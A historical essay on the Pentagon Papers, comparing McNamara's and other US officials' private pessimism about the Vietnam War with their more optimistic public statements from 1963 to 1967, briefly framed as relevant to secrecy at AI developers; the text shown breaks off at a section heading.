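# Private pessimism and public optimism about the Vietnam War, and the same risk at AI developers

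## The war, the officials and the secret study

The Pentagon Papers are the US Defense Department's secret history of American decisions on Vietnam from the 1940s to 1968. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, commissioned it in June 1967, during the war, and Daniel Ellsberg, one of its many authors, leaked it to the press in 1971. Readers could then compare what officials had written to one another with what the same officials had told the public. For much of the 1960s, the private assessments were much more pessimistic. Any institution that knows more about a danger than outsiders do can end up with one account for itself and another for the public. This could also happen at the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which now know more about the dangers of those models than outsiders do.

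### From advisers to the Tet offensive

The Geneva Accords of 1954 ended France's colonial war in Indochina and divided Vietnam between a communist government in Hanoi and an anti-communist one in Saigon. By 1960 communist-led guerrillas, the Viet Cong, were fighting the Saigon government with help from the North. Successive American presidents backed Saigon, largely because of the domino theory, which held that if South Vietnam fell to communism, its neighbours would follow.

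When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, about 900 or 1,000 American military personnel were in South Vietnam. The government did not publish the number. The historian Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* that the Geneva terms allowed only 685 advisers, even on a generous reading, so the United States was already over the limit. Late that year Kennedy decided to send far more advisers, and pilots who would fly missions themselves. A new headquarters, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), opened in Saigon in February 1962. *MACV*, the Army's official history of the command (Cosmas 2006), describes it as small and temporary at first.

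In November 1963 South Vietnamese generals overthrew and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem, with American encouragement. Three weeks later Kennedy was assassinated and Lyndon Johnson succeeded him. General William Westmoreland took over MACV the following June, and his main concern was still to improve the South Vietnamese forces, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of June 22*. In August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Johnson ordered air strikes in reply. Congress then passed a resolution that the administration regarded as the equivalent of a declaration of war, as Neil Sheehan (1971) reported in the *New York Times*. In February 1965 Johnson ordered the sustained bombing of North Vietnam, called Rolling Thunder. Two battalions of Marines landed at Da Nang in March to guard an air base. By July Johnson had approved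 44 battalions of ground troops.

Moïse's figures give the scale:

| Year | US military personnel in South Vietnam, 31 December | US combat deaths in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 3,200 | 11 |
| 1963 | 16,300 | 78 |
| 1965 | 184,300 | 1,369 |
| 1967 | 485,600 | 9,377 |
| 1968 | 536,100 | 14,589 |

Washington never let American forces invade North Vietnam or Laos on a large scale, so their commanders placed much of their hope in attrition, which meant killing or disabling enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced. At the end of January 1968, during the lunar new year holiday of Tet, communist forces attacked across South Vietnam in strength that the American command, MACV, had badly underestimated. They lost a very large number of men but kept up heavy fighting until late June. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked President Johnson to raise the American force from 506,000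 to about 732,000. Johnson sent only a fraction of the increase, and on 31 March he announced that he would limit the bombing and would not seek re-election. American troops fought on under Richard Nixon until early 1973.

### The officials

McNamara ran the Defense Department from 1961 until February 1968. He had begun his career doing statistical analysis for the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, and he wanted briefings full of numbers, which he remembered startlingly well. For most of 1963 he pressed subordinates for statistics that showed progress. By December he was admitting that the war was going badly, but he kept recommending escalation.

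His closest aide on Vietnam was John McNaughton, a former Harvard law professor who headed International Security Affairs, the Pentagon office for the political side of military policy. McNaughton helped plan the bombing of the North and also wrote some of the gloomiest memoranda in the Papers. He died in a plane crash in July 1967. Alain Enthoven led the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, where civilians tested military proposals with quantitative studies. Their work gave them a professional reason to doubt the generals' requests.

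Two other bodies supplied much of Washington's information about the war. MACV, under General Paul Harkins and then Westmoreland, both fought the war and reported on its progress. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had its own covert operations in the region, but its analysts mostly assessed a war that others commanded, so they could call it a failure without condemning their own work.

Leslie Gelb, who directed the secret study, recalled in an interview for WNYC Studios' *What The Press Missed About the Pentagon Papers* that almost everybody in the government felt the war was not going well, but that "very, very few" in the Pentagon, the State Department or the White House opposed it outright. Most accepted the domino theory. Many who thought the war was going badly concluded that the United States should fight it harder or differently, so a pessimistic memorandum is weak evidence that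 its author wanted to get out.

### How the study came to be written and published

McNamara ordered the studies on 17 June 1967 and asked that they be "encyclopedic and objective". He expected six people to finish in three months. The work took a year and a half and thirty-six professionals, who stayed about four months each on average. Many left before finishing their sections because their superiors wanted them back. Gelb described this in the covering letter to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Final Report OSD Vietnam Task Force & Index* (1969), which he sent to McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, five days before Nixon took office. Gelb counted 43 volumes, though later writers usually give 47. The study ran to about 7,000 pages, about 3,000 of them narrative and the rest government documents.

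McNamara's reasons for the study are disputed. He said afterwards that he had wanted to preserve a record for researchers. Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, learned of the project only later and suspected that McNamara was gathering ammunition for Robert Kennedy's presidential campaign. Correll (2007), in *The Pentagon Papers*, finds the motive unclear and doubts McNamara's remark that the project was "hardly a secret". Morton Halperin, the Pentagon official who supervised Gelb, said that the team avoided interviews and used a top-secret classification to hide the study from Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, who they feared would tell Johnson and get it cancelled.

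The team produced just 15 copies. Two went to RAND, a research centre that did much defence work. On 1 October 1969 Ellsberg, who had turned against the war, began copying RAND's volumes at night. He gave most of them to Sheehan in March 1971, and the *Times* published its first article on 13 June. The Nixon administration won a court order that stopped the series after three instalments, but other newspapers took up the story from their own copies. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the ban.

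The public saw only part of the study in 1971. Gelb estimated that the *Times* had printed about five percent. Senator Mike Gravel read a much longer version into the record of Congress, and a House committee issued a third version with the administration's deletions. *Complete Pentagon Papers at Last!* (Prados, 2011) recounts that Ellsberg had kept back four volumes on peace negotiations, which the government did not fully declassify until 2002. The complete text came out on 13 June 2011, forty years to the day after the first article. The National Archives (2011) calculated that about 34 percent of its pages were not in the Gravel edition.

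The study's broad story surprised few people who had followed the war. Editors at the *Washington Post* wrote in June 1971 that it was "not new in its essence". Reporters in Saigon had been describing a failing war for years. The study added proof, in officials' own words and with dates, that people in charge had thought so too.

### How far the Papers can be trusted

The proof has gaps, especially about Rusk and Johnson. The analysts worked mainly from the files of McNamara and McNaughton, with some papers from William Bundy, the State Department's senior official for East Asia. They had no access to White House files and were told not to interview the main participants. The news magazine Time pointed out in June 1971 that they also lacked minutes of the National Security Council and transcripts of telephone calls. Rusk hardly appears, because he disliked putting advice on paper and saved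 his most sensitive views for talks alone with the President. Johnson's views are even harder to establish. Hedrick Smith, whose account of the study ran beside Sheehan's first article, noted that final recommendations to a president were often written to fit what he had already said at meetings of which the analysts had no record.

Most of the surviving evidence comes from one department, and a large share of it from the offices of two men who lost faith in the war, so the record is skewed towards doubt. Readers can use it to establish that a bleak assessment existed, when it was written and often who received it. But the Papers contain little evidence of whether Johnson or Rusk privately agreed.

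About half of the study's authors were serving officers and a quarter were civil servants, and Smith reported that probably two-thirds of the group had worked on Vietnam for the government before. Gelb admitted that they had "prejudices and axes to grind" which showed at times. In the CIA's *The 'Pentagon Papers'* (1971), an internal memorandum on the damage from the leak, an officer called the study tendentious and "axe-grindingly selective", closer to a prosecutor's background file than to a balanced history. The study's authors had treated the CIA's own forecasts rather kindly, so this criticism did not come from wounded pride.

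The same officer complained more specifically that the study has no volume of internal documents for the Johnson administration, and Gelb's outline confirms this. The study has volumes of public statements by every administration from Truman to Johnson, but its volumes of internal documents cover only Roosevelt to Kennedy. The analysts clearly had internal documents from the Johnson years, because they quote them throughout the narrative, and the Gravel edition added a set of them. But anyone comparing private with public words for the years in which half a million Americans went to war has to rely more heavily on documents that other people selected.

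Officials could also use pessimistic memoranda to argue for a policy. One of the Pentagon analysts warned that the reasons officials gave in widely circulated papers "do not reliably indicate why recommendations were made the way they were". When McNamara told Johnson in March 1964 that the situation was growing worse, he was also recommending that the military prepare to bomb the North, and a more optimistic report would have weakened his case. The Papers are therefore strong evidence of what officials told one another, but weaker evidence of what they thought.

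### Belief, assessment and statement

A *private belief* is what a person thinks, whether or not they write it down or tell a superior. An *internal assessment* is a written judgment meant for use inside a government or company. A *public statement* is what the same people, or their institution, tell the press, legislators, investors or citizens. Information can drop out between the private belief and the internal assessment, or between the assessment and the public statement.

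The loss at the first step leaves few traces. Gelb complained that some documents came from clever, well-informed men who "desired to say only a part" of what they knew. In the summer of 1967, Moïse writes, intelligence analysts at MACV gave other agencies estimates of enemy strength that they themselves believed were unrealistically low, because their commanders wanted a low total. One of the analysts later published an article about it titled "Being Ordered to Lie". An official in Washington who repeated such a number to reporters would have passed on the internal assessment faithfully and still misled the public. Detecting a case like this requires a witness or a second set of estimates, because the memoranda and the speeches would agree.

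Officials can also give wrong numbers when everyone involved is honest and nobody is trying to please. MACV sent Washington a daily count of American dead that included only the deaths reported to the right office in time. The count was often well short, and Moïse thinks Johnson probably never understood this.

The Papers document the second step, from assessment to statement, well. One way officials could mislead at this step was by saying something untrue. At a press conference on 5 August 1964, a reporter asked McNamara whether he knew of any incidents between South Vietnamese and North Vietnamese vessels before the clash in the Gulf of Tonkin. He replied, "No, none that I know of." South Vietnamese commandos under Westmoreland's command had raided two North Vietnamese islands in the gulf on the night of 30 July. McNamara regularly received memoranda on planned and completed raids of this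 kind, so it is hard to believe he didn't know.

The other way was a *misleading omission*, a true statement that leaves out something that would change the listener's conclusion. From the end of 1961 the government published reasonably accurate totals of American personnel in Vietnam but did not publicize that some of them were flying combat missions. A citizen who took the totals for a count of advisers would have misunderstood what the country was doing.

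Omission is easier to defend than falsehood, and some silence is legitimate in wartime because the enemy reads the newspapers too. But officials tend to need falsehoods to protect their silence. Time reported that in December 1964 the National Security Council ordered officials to make no public statement about American air strikes in Laos unless a plane was lost. If one was, they were to insist that the aircraft had only been escorting reconnaissance flights. In April 1965 Johnson let the Marines at Da Nang go on the offensive and directed that "premature publicity be avoided". By Correll's account, the White House then kept denying that the mission of the ground troops had changed.

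## What officials wrote in private and said in public, 1963 to 1967

McNamara is the easiest official to check because he sent Johnson long memoranda on the state of the war, several of them right after trips to Saigon, and often spoke to reporters soon after writing one. The table compares six of his private assessments with the public statement closest in time to each. It labels a public statement false if he had just written the opposite, misleading by omission if it was true but left out what mattered, and consistent if listeners learned roughly what Johnson had learned.

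| Private assessment | What he wrote | Nearest public statement | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 1963 | On current trends, South Vietnam will probably end up under communist control | Same day: "every reason to believe" that South Vietnamese plans will succeed | False |
| 30 November 1965 | Expect 1,000 American deaths a month, with even odds of a stand-off in early 1967 | 29 November: the United States has stopped losing, but the war will be long | Consistent in tone; omits the odds and the deaths |
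| 14 October 1966 | Military results somewhat better than expected; pacification going backward; "the prognosis is bad" | Mid-October: military progress has "exceeded our expectations" | Misleading by omission |
| 19 May 1967 (draft) | No attractive course; a large escalation could end in national disaster | 12 July: reporters take his briefing as criticism of Westmoreland's management | Too far apart to judge |
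| June 1967 (draft) | "Strategic" bombing of the North will at best be unproductive | 25 August: tells senators that bombing cannot stop the enemy's operations in the South | Consistent on what bombing could do |
| 1 November 1967 | The present course is dangerous and costly; stop the bombing | 29 November: leaves for the World Bank without public dissent | Misleading by omission |

The record from 1963 to 1967 only partly fits the simplest reading of the Pentagon Papers, that officials knew the war was failing and told the public they were winning it. What officials wrote and said in December 1963 and October 1966 fits that reading well. But McNamara had doubts earlier than the Pentagon Papers concluded, he once gave Johnson better news than his own memoranda supported, and in August 1967 he told senators much of what he believed about the bombing.

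### Doubts and announcements in 1963

The study says that "optimism dominated official thinking" in 1962 and 1963. *The Fall of 1963* (Basha i Novosejt, 2019) argues that this was truer of the administration's public statements than of its private discussions. In the autumn of 1962 the government's task force on Southeast Asia called the war "basically a stand-off with no clear prospect of victory for either side". Some months earlier Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's head of intelligence, had complained of a "wave of discouragement" at the Pentagon, which surprised him because he thought the evidence was encouraging. Some of the most telling evidence is in the records of White House meetings, which were not available to the study.

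McNamara visited Vietnam in the early autumn of 1963 with General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In his notes he called one part of the strategic hamlet programme "miserably planned". The programme gathered farmers into fortified villages to separate them from the guerrillas. He wrote that there had been progress in the Mekong Delta, "but not working as much as they claim". Early in October the White House announced that McNamara and Taylor believed the United States could complete the main part of its military task by the end of 1965. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Vietnam Victory by the End of '65 Envisaged by U.S."

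Kennedy had asked McNamara in private whether the plan assumed that the war was going well. McNamara said he believed the military campaign would be complete by the end of 1965. If it took longer, he said, the Americans could train the South Vietnamese to take over and still bring most of their own men home. "We need a way to get out of Vietnam," McNamara told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. Kennedy agreed to the date, saying "Let's say it anyway," and added that they could pick a new one in 1965 if it did not work out.

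Basha i Novosejt concludes that McNamara never tied withdrawal to victory and chose to sound optimistic in public because optimism kept his plan on schedule. The second claim is well supported. McNamara wrote in his trip notes that villagers would lose the will to resist if they heard that the Americans had doubts. But he was not simply hiding despair, because the first premise he gave Kennedy was that the fighting would be over in time. The announcement matched what he had said in private but left out that he meant to withdraw whether or not the war was won, and newspaper readers took the withdrawal plan as a forecast of victory.

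In December he made no such forecast. Seven weeks after the coup against Diem he spent two days in Vietnam, and on 21 December he sent Johnson the report that Baumann reprints in *Excerpt from the Pentagon Papers (1963–1964)*. It began, "The situation is very disturbing." Unless trends changed within two or three months, he wrote, they would lead "to neutralization at best and more likely to a Communist-controlled state". Neutralization meant a settlement that took South Vietnam out of the American camp. He called the generals who had replaced Diem "indecisive and drifting". The American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, had almost no official contact with General Harkins and was sending Washington reports with military implications without showing them to him. In the key provinces south and west of Saigon, the Viet Cong had destroyed almost all the major roads and were collecting taxes at will.

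McNamara also admitted that the Americans had relied too heavily on distorted South Vietnamese reports. He thought conditions in the countryside had probably been deteriorating since July, much faster than Washington had realised. If he was right, the war was already getting worse when the October announcement went out.

That same day McNamara told the press, accurately, that he had seen the results of a very substantial increase in Viet Cong activity. He then said that he had reviewed the South Vietnamese plans and that "we have every reason to believe they will be successful". In his report to Johnson he had written that realistic pacification plans "must be prepared", so on the most important front the plans he was praising did not yet exist. He closed the report by allowing that he might be too pessimistic, and he thought the northern and central provinces were in considerably better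 shape, but neither point justifies "every reason to believe". In his 1995 memoir he conceded that the remark was an overstatement at best, and added that he had worried about the effect of discouraging words on allies and enemies. Of the six public statements in the table, this is the only one that his own memorandum directly contradicts.

### November 1965 and the budget that followed

American troops fought their first large battle against North Vietnamese regulars in mid-November 1965, in the Ia Drang valley. McNamara flew to Vietnam with General Earle Wheeler, who had succeeded Taylor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a* dates the trip to 28 and 29 November and his report to the 30th.

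He told Johnson that the Saigon government was "surviving, but not acquiring wide support", according to the extracts in *This Day In History*. He expected the enemy to grow from the equivalent of 110 battalions to more than 150 by the end of 1966. The United States could seek a compromise and keep its commitment small, or press on for a military solution with no guarantee of success. If it pressed on, "U.S. killed in action can be expected to reach 1,000 a month". He saw about an even chance that the reinforcements he recommended would lead only to a stand-off in early 1967, with much heavier fighting and pacification still stalled.

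The forecast of deaths proved close. Moïse's totals average about 780 American combat deaths a month in 1967 and about 1,200 in 1968. Johnson had seen the warning before he committed most of those men. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume III, Vietnam, June–December 1965* records that McNamara revised the memorandum on 7 December and that the President saw both versions.

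As McNamara left Saigon on 29 November, he told reporters that the United States had stopped losing the war, but that the enemy's decision to stand and fight meant it would be a long one. The public therefore heard roughly what Johnson heard about how long the war would last. But the public was not told, as Johnson was, of an even chance that another year of fighting, with deaths rising towards a thousand a month, would end in a bigger stand-off. A family with a son of draft age might accept a long war that was likely to end in success, but think differently about one with those odds.

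Congress received a more misleading account than reporters did. In January 1966 McNamara presented a budget for the year ending in June 1967, based on the assumption that the war would be over by then. *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968* (Basha i Novosejt, 2019) reports that McNamara, at Johnson's request and against his own judgement, had put off asking for the full cost of the 1965 escalation. By spring he had concluded that he would need another $14 billion if the build-up continued at the same pace.

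The administration had disclosed the assumption. When Johnson told reporters in December 1966 that he would ask for another $9 billion to $10 billion, he reminded them that he had promised a supplementary request if the fighting had not ended. But McNamara had written only weeks before presenting the budget that a stand-off in early 1967 was as likely as not. Legislators who voted on the figures did not know how little confidence he had in the assumption. That omission was misleading, and the budget fell billions of dollars short.

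### A gloomy spring in 1966

McNamara privately grew more pessimistic about the war over the next few months. Basha i Novosejt writes that by the spring of 1966 he had effectively concluded that the United States was "on a losing wicket in Vietnam", and McNaughton recorded in a diary how badly he wanted to order the troops out. He thought the bombing of the North was a "side show of minor military importance", useful mainly as something to trade away in negotiations.

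Some of McNamara's pessimism reached the public. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that if the South Vietnamese chose a form of government other than democracy, "we would adhere to that choice". In private he accepted that such a choice might let the Viet Cong take over. An attentive senator could have noticed that this was a retreat. In May the journalist Stewart Alsop published a long, admiring profile in which McNamara said of Vietnam, "I've failed". Alsop had met with him regularly since the previous autumn.

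McNamara was more guarded in some government meetings than he was with Alsop. In June 1966 Johnson's advisers met to discuss bombing North Vietnam's oil depots, a step McNamara had tried to delay. By then Johnson had evidently made up his mind. McNamara told the meeting that no senior military leader recommended anything other than going ahead. Alone with Johnson, he said, "it just scares me to see what we're doing there", and warned that the enemy might be able to keep going almost indefinitely. An official who read only the minutes would have thought he supported the raids.

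### October 1966

The clearest comparison comes from mid-October 1966, when McNamara returned from another trip to Vietnam. Asked in Washington how the war was going, he answered that "military progress in the past twelve months has exceeded our expectations". His answer is in ABC radio's news review for the week ending 16 October, which is available from Past Daily, an archive of old broadcasts.

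*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, dated 14 October, opens with a reminder of the even odds McNamara had given a year before. He was now slightly less gloomy on one point: "We have done somewhat better militarily than I anticipated." He wrote that American reinforcements had stopped the enemy from winning outright and that the bombing had done the North some harm. The next paragraph begins, "My concern continues, however, in other respects", and most of the remaining several thousand words explain that concern.

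The remark to the press was true, and it was a fair paraphrase of the sentence about doing better militarily, though it left out the "somewhat". But listeners could not know what McNamara had expected. Most would suppose that he had expected to do reasonably well and had now done better than that. His forecast, which was secret, had been very low, with about an even chance of heading for a stand-off.

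He also doubted that the military results would bring the war closer to an end. He called the number of enemy soldiers killed "the one thing demonstrably going for us" and put it at more than 60,000 a year, even after allowing for exaggeration in the reports. But he saw no sign that enemy morale was about to break, and he thought the enemy could more than replace its losses through infiltration and recruitment. He believed the enemy had given up on a quick military victory and was now "keeping us busy and waiting us out".

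He was even blunter about pacification, which he wrote had "if anything gone backward". Compared with two or four years earlier, the enemy's regional forces and part-time guerrillas were larger, attacks and sabotage had increased, more roads and railways were closed, and the government controlled little, if any, more of the population. Full security existed nowhere, "not even behind the US Marines' lines and in Saigon". There was almost no contested area where South Vietnamese troops had cleared the enemy out and stayed long enough for civilian teams to sleep in the villages and survive. He wrote that the United States was "no better, and if anything worse off" in what he called the important war, the one for the loyalty of the people.

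McNamara said that the bombing had neither much affected infiltration nor cracked Hanoi's morale, and that the intelligence agencies agreed. Attack flights over the North had tripled, from about 4,000 a month at the end of 1965 to 12,000. He calculated that 1,000 or even 5,000 more a month would make no significant difference. Even if North Vietnam's roads lost a third of their capacity and the fighting doubled, they could still supply the Communist forces in the South. He saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon", and thought the chance of a satisfactory end within two years was poor.

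He then recommended holding American forces at 470,000, building a barrier of fences, mines and sensors against infiltration, stopping the increase in bombing, putting far more effort into pacification, and pressing for negotiations. He wanted the country to prepare "openly" for a longer war, but his public remark gave it little reason to do so.

The judgement that he misled by omission rests on a single quoted sentence, and a full record of what he told reporters on his return could soften it. But his statements over the next two months also support it. On 5 November, three days before the congressional elections, he spoke to reporters on the lawn of Johnson's ranch in Texas. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records him saying that the communist forces had been approaching possible victory some fifteen months earlier, but that now "a military victory is beyond their grasp". That statement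 too agrees with the memorandum. He also announced that draft calls would fall in 1967 and that troop increases would be much smaller than in 1966, and said he expected air operations to level off.

These were nearly the same recommendations he had made to Johnson three weeks before, but without the reasons. He had told Johnson to level off because more men would not break the enemy's will and more bombs would not stop the supplies. Reporters heard about levelling off just after they heard that the enemy could no longer win, so they could easily take it as a result of success. He also indicated that the military situation had improved enough to move more South Vietnamese forces into rural reconstruction. He had made that argument in the memorandum too, but there he also reported that pacification had "thoroughly stalled" and that Saigon's army was weak in "dedication, direction and discipline".

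At another news conference, in Austin on 6 December, a reporter reminded Johnson that he was supposed to have seen the light at the end of the tunnel, and asked whether he expected to come out of it in 1967. "I would not speculate on that," he replied (Johnson, 1966, *The President's News Conference at Austin, Texas*). McNamara, standing with him, repeated that the build-up would level off. Neither man claimed at the conference that the end was near, or explained why it was not.

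Ellsberg flew home on McNamara's plane that October. He described the flight thirty-six years later in his 2002 memoir, *Secrets*, when he had long known the text of the memorandum and had spent decades accusing the government of lying about the war. As he remembers it, McNamara was arguing with Robert Komer, the White House official responsible for pacification, and called Ellsberg over to settle the matter. Komer believed that pacification had made progress, while McNamara believed that things were worse than a year before. Ellsberg said they were much the same. McNamara took this as proof of his own view, because the United States had put in more than 100,000 extra troops, and if nothing had improved, the underlying situation must be worse. After the plane landed outside Washington, McNamara told the waiting reporters that he had seen great progress in every dimension of the effort.

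The memorandum supports the part of the story set on the plane, since McNamara wrote much the same thing to Johnson. The part on the ground is less certain, because ABC quoted him only on military progress. If he really claimed progress in every dimension, he told reporters something he had just denied in writing, and his October statement belongs with the one from December 1963. But the sentence broadcast at the time is better evidence than a memory of the period, so it is safer to conclude that he left out what he had told Johnson than that he contradicted it.

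### Denials and candour in the summer of 1967

In the spring of 1967 Westmoreland asked for 200,000 more men. McNamara responded with a draft for Johnson, dated 19 May, which McNaughton prepared and McNamara signed. A typed note on the first page warned that nobody had checked the data, but Johnson saw the draft anyway. *McNamara in 67*, by Peter Osnos, an editor of McNamara's memoir, calls it McNamara's first written break with the President and suggests that he may not have recognised it as one.

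In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara (1967) wrote that "there appears to be no attractive course of action". He thought the war between large units was "going well" and that nobody still believed the United States was in danger of losing it militarily. But the struggle against the Viet Cong in the villages was going badly, and he wrote that "there is rot in the fabric". He warned that granting Westmoreland's request for more troops would create irresistible pressure to widen the war into Laos, Cambodia and perhaps North Vietnam, and "could lead to a major national disaster". He proposed sending no more than 30,000 men and confining most of the bombing to the southern part of North Vietnam. McNamara expected "neither military defeat nor military victory", whether or not Westmoreland got the troops he wanted.

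The draft also included a plan for what to tell the public. The administration would consistently say that its only aim had always been to let the South Vietnamese decide their own future. It would declare that it had already blocked or offset the North's intervention, and that once South Vietnam had held its elections in September "we will have achieved success". A few pages later, McNamara and McNaughton thought that if Saigon made no progress towards a political settlement, the position would be no worse than before, because by then "the definition of 'success' will have been changed".

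They could defend the narrow definition because Johnson, Rusk and McNamara had all described the American commitment in roughly those terms over the years. But the draft conceded that American officials had at various times told Congress and the public of larger goals. The Joint Chiefs protested on 1 June that the narrow version changed American objectives and no longer justified much of what the country had done in the previous two years. Under the plan, officials could have announced a success that was true by definition, and most listeners would have taken it as good news about the war.

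In June, in a later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara in effect described a stalemate. He wrote that combat in the South was intense and progress slow, "a situation which it is within the power of the enemy to perpetuate". He then visited Vietnam again, and on his return on 12 July he told Johnson that there was no military stalemate.

He may have meant the word "military" strictly. He had written in May that the war between large units was going well, and commanders in Saigon had just spent several days briefing him. Or he may have changed his mind, or softened his view for a president who did not want to hear it. In any case, his memoranda are not a consistent record of what he thought, and this time he gave the hopeful account in private.

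His public words that day were less reassuring. When he briefed reporters at the White House, they thought he was questioning how Westmoreland was managing the war, which upset Westmoreland. *Notes of Meeting* (1967), taken by the presidential aide Tom Johnson on 13 July, shows the President smoothing things over. The President said that Westmoreland's team was the best they had ever seen, that Westmoreland would get the troops he needed, and that they would announce the numbers in a few weeks. General Wheeler objected that publishing any numbers would tell the enemy what was coming.

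By August the White House thought it had to fight the word "stalemate". In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, an official describes using charts from Walt Rostow to persuade someone that stalemate was not "a valid or useful concept", although progress was "painfully slow".

That same month McNamara gave his most candid public account of the bombing. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b* describes a dispute inside the administration from January to July 1967 between people who wanted a greatly expanded air campaign and "disillusioned doves" who wanted to relax or suspend it. A Senate subcommittee on military preparedness, chaired by John Stennis of Mississippi, sided with the generals. In August it heard a series of commanders argue that civilians were holding back the air war by refusing to approve the targets that mattered. McNamara testified in closed session on 25 August, and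 the Pentagon released his prepared statement to the press.

He told the senators that enemy forces in the South needed so few supplies from outside that a small number of trucks could carry them. He did not believe that heavier bombing would break Hanoi's will. He had seen no report indicating that bombing could stop the enemy's operations in the South, short of virtually annihilating North Vietnam and its people.

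That is close to what he had told Johnson. In the June draft he had written that, within prudent limits, "'strategic' bombing of North Vietnam will at best be unproductive", and that nothing short of toppling the Hanoi government would force a settlement while Hanoi still thought it could win in the South. The CIA had advised him that none of the proposed bombing plans would weaken Hanoi's determination or reduce supplies enough to affect the war. The point about North Vietnam's roads dates from October 1966, so the President had read roughly the same thing ten months before senators and newspaper readers learned it in August 1967.

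McNamara did not tell the subcommittee everything he had told Johnson. He defended the restricted bombing programme then in force, although in June he had urged Johnson to drop it, because simply continuing it "serves none of our positive objectives", and to move most of the bombing south of the 20th parallel. Nor did he give the senators his opinion of the Saigon government, which he had called "still largely corrupt, incompetent and unresponsive" in the June draft. He also had a reason to be candid about the weakness of bombing, since it was his best argument for stopping the generals from getting more targets. In October 1966 and November 1967, by contrast, a full public account would have undercut the policy of a president he still served.

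The subcommittee was not persuaded. It sided with the commanders and called for heavier bombing.

### November 1967

On 1 November McNamara gave Johnson another memorandum, arguing that continuing on the present course would be dangerous, would take many lives and would not satisfy the American people. He wanted the United States to cap its effort, halt the bombing of the North by the end of the year and hand more of the ground fighting to the South Vietnamese. Johnson did not share the memorandum with the outside advisers who met at the White House the next day to consider the war, and they encouraged him to carry on.

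Four weeks later, on 29 November, Johnson announced that McNamara was leaving to run the World Bank. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Robert S. McNamara Announces He Will Resign as Secretary of Defense*, McNamara had by then publicly supported the conduct of the war for well over a year while doubting that it was working. In his own statement, he cited personal reasons and a long-standing interest in the bank's work. Journalists suspected a quarrel over the war, but they could not report that McNamara, who had run it for almost seven years, had just advised Johnson to stop the bombing. He stayed in office for three more months, into the first weeks of the Tet offensive, without making that advice public.

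## How analysts and the military command measured the war

The Vietnam War had no front lines to follow on a map, so McNamara and the generals measured progress by counting things such as bombing sorties, trucks on the trails through Laos, enemy dead and hamlets under government control. Civilian analysts at the CIA and in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office concluded from such counts that the war would last many years, if the United States could win it at all. MACV, the U.S. military command in Vietnam, used many of the same counts as evidence that it was winning. At first the analysts and MACV disagreed mostly about how to interpret the counts. In 1967 they also disputed the number of enemy soldiers, and senior officials wrote that they feared how the press would interpret a higher figure.

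### The bombing studies

On 2 April 1965, a month after Rolling Thunder began, John McCone, the director of the CIA, sent a memorandum of warning to Rusk, McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and Maxwell Taylor, by then the ambassador in Saigon. In the extracts in Time's *Pentagon Papers*, McCone wrote that the strikes had if anything "hardened" Hanoi's attitude, and that pressure to stop the bombing would grow by the week. He wrote that the United States would have to send more and more men "without materially improving the chances of victory", and would find itself in the jungle "in a military effort that we cannot win".

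McCone forecast the next three years well, but he wanted Johnson to bomb the North much harder, not withdraw. He thought ground troops would achieve little otherwise. Two historians later wrote that someone had apparently kept the memorandum from Johnson. Harold Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the agency's own history of these years, replies that they offered no documents to support this, and that McCone had criticised the policy to Johnson in person on 20 April. McCone also enclosed a copy of the memorandum in a letter to the President on 28 April.

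McNamara attached extracts from three studies of the bombing to his October 1966 memorandum to Johnson. In the first, from March 1966, the CIA reported that a year of bombing had made it harder and somewhat more expensive for North Vietnam to move men and supplies, but that the flow to the South had increased. It thought air attacks almost certainly could not bring about "a meaningful reduction" in that flow. In the second, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, reviewed the bombing up to 12 September, including the oil depot raids that McNamara had worried about in June. They found no sign of a fuel shortage, no serious transport problems and no evidence that the raids had significantly weakened morale. They also found that the bombing was holding back the North's economy and had made Hanoi abandon some development plans.

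The third study came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that worked for the Pentagon. It had assembled a group of scientists that summer to assess the bombing, and they reported on 29 August. They relied heavily on existing intelligence and called their findings "merely sharpened conclusions of numerous Intelligence summaries". They found that most of the enemy's weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, so North Vietnam was neither the source of the supplies nor the bottleneck on the route. The country was also good at improvising transport, and its economy was so primitive that bombing could directly affect only a small part of the population.

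The scientists reached five conclusions:

1. By July 1966 the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level.
2. Aid from the Soviet Union and China had more than made up for the damage.
3. Heavier bombing would probably not change this, even if the United States mined Haiphong, the main port.
4. Bombing might set some limit on how large a war Hanoi could support, but nobody could say what the limit was or show that Hanoi was near it.
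5. The bombing had produced no tangible effect on North Vietnam's will to fight, and there was no basis for expecting it to prove decisive.

The third conclusion contradicted both McCone's remedy and the generals'. *The Air Force in Vietnam* (Van Staaveren, 1969), an official Air Force history, records that the Air Force wanted to bomb or mine Haiphong because an estimated 85 percent of North Vietnam's war-supporting imports came through it. The scientists had considered that proposal and expected the supplies to get through anyway.

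The three studies agreed, but they were not three independent studies, because the scientists had used the agencies' own reports. The generals could also fairly object to the fourth conclusion. The scientists could show that Hanoi was sustaining the war it was fighting in 1966, but they could not rule out that it would have fought harder if the bombing had stopped.

### How long attrition would take

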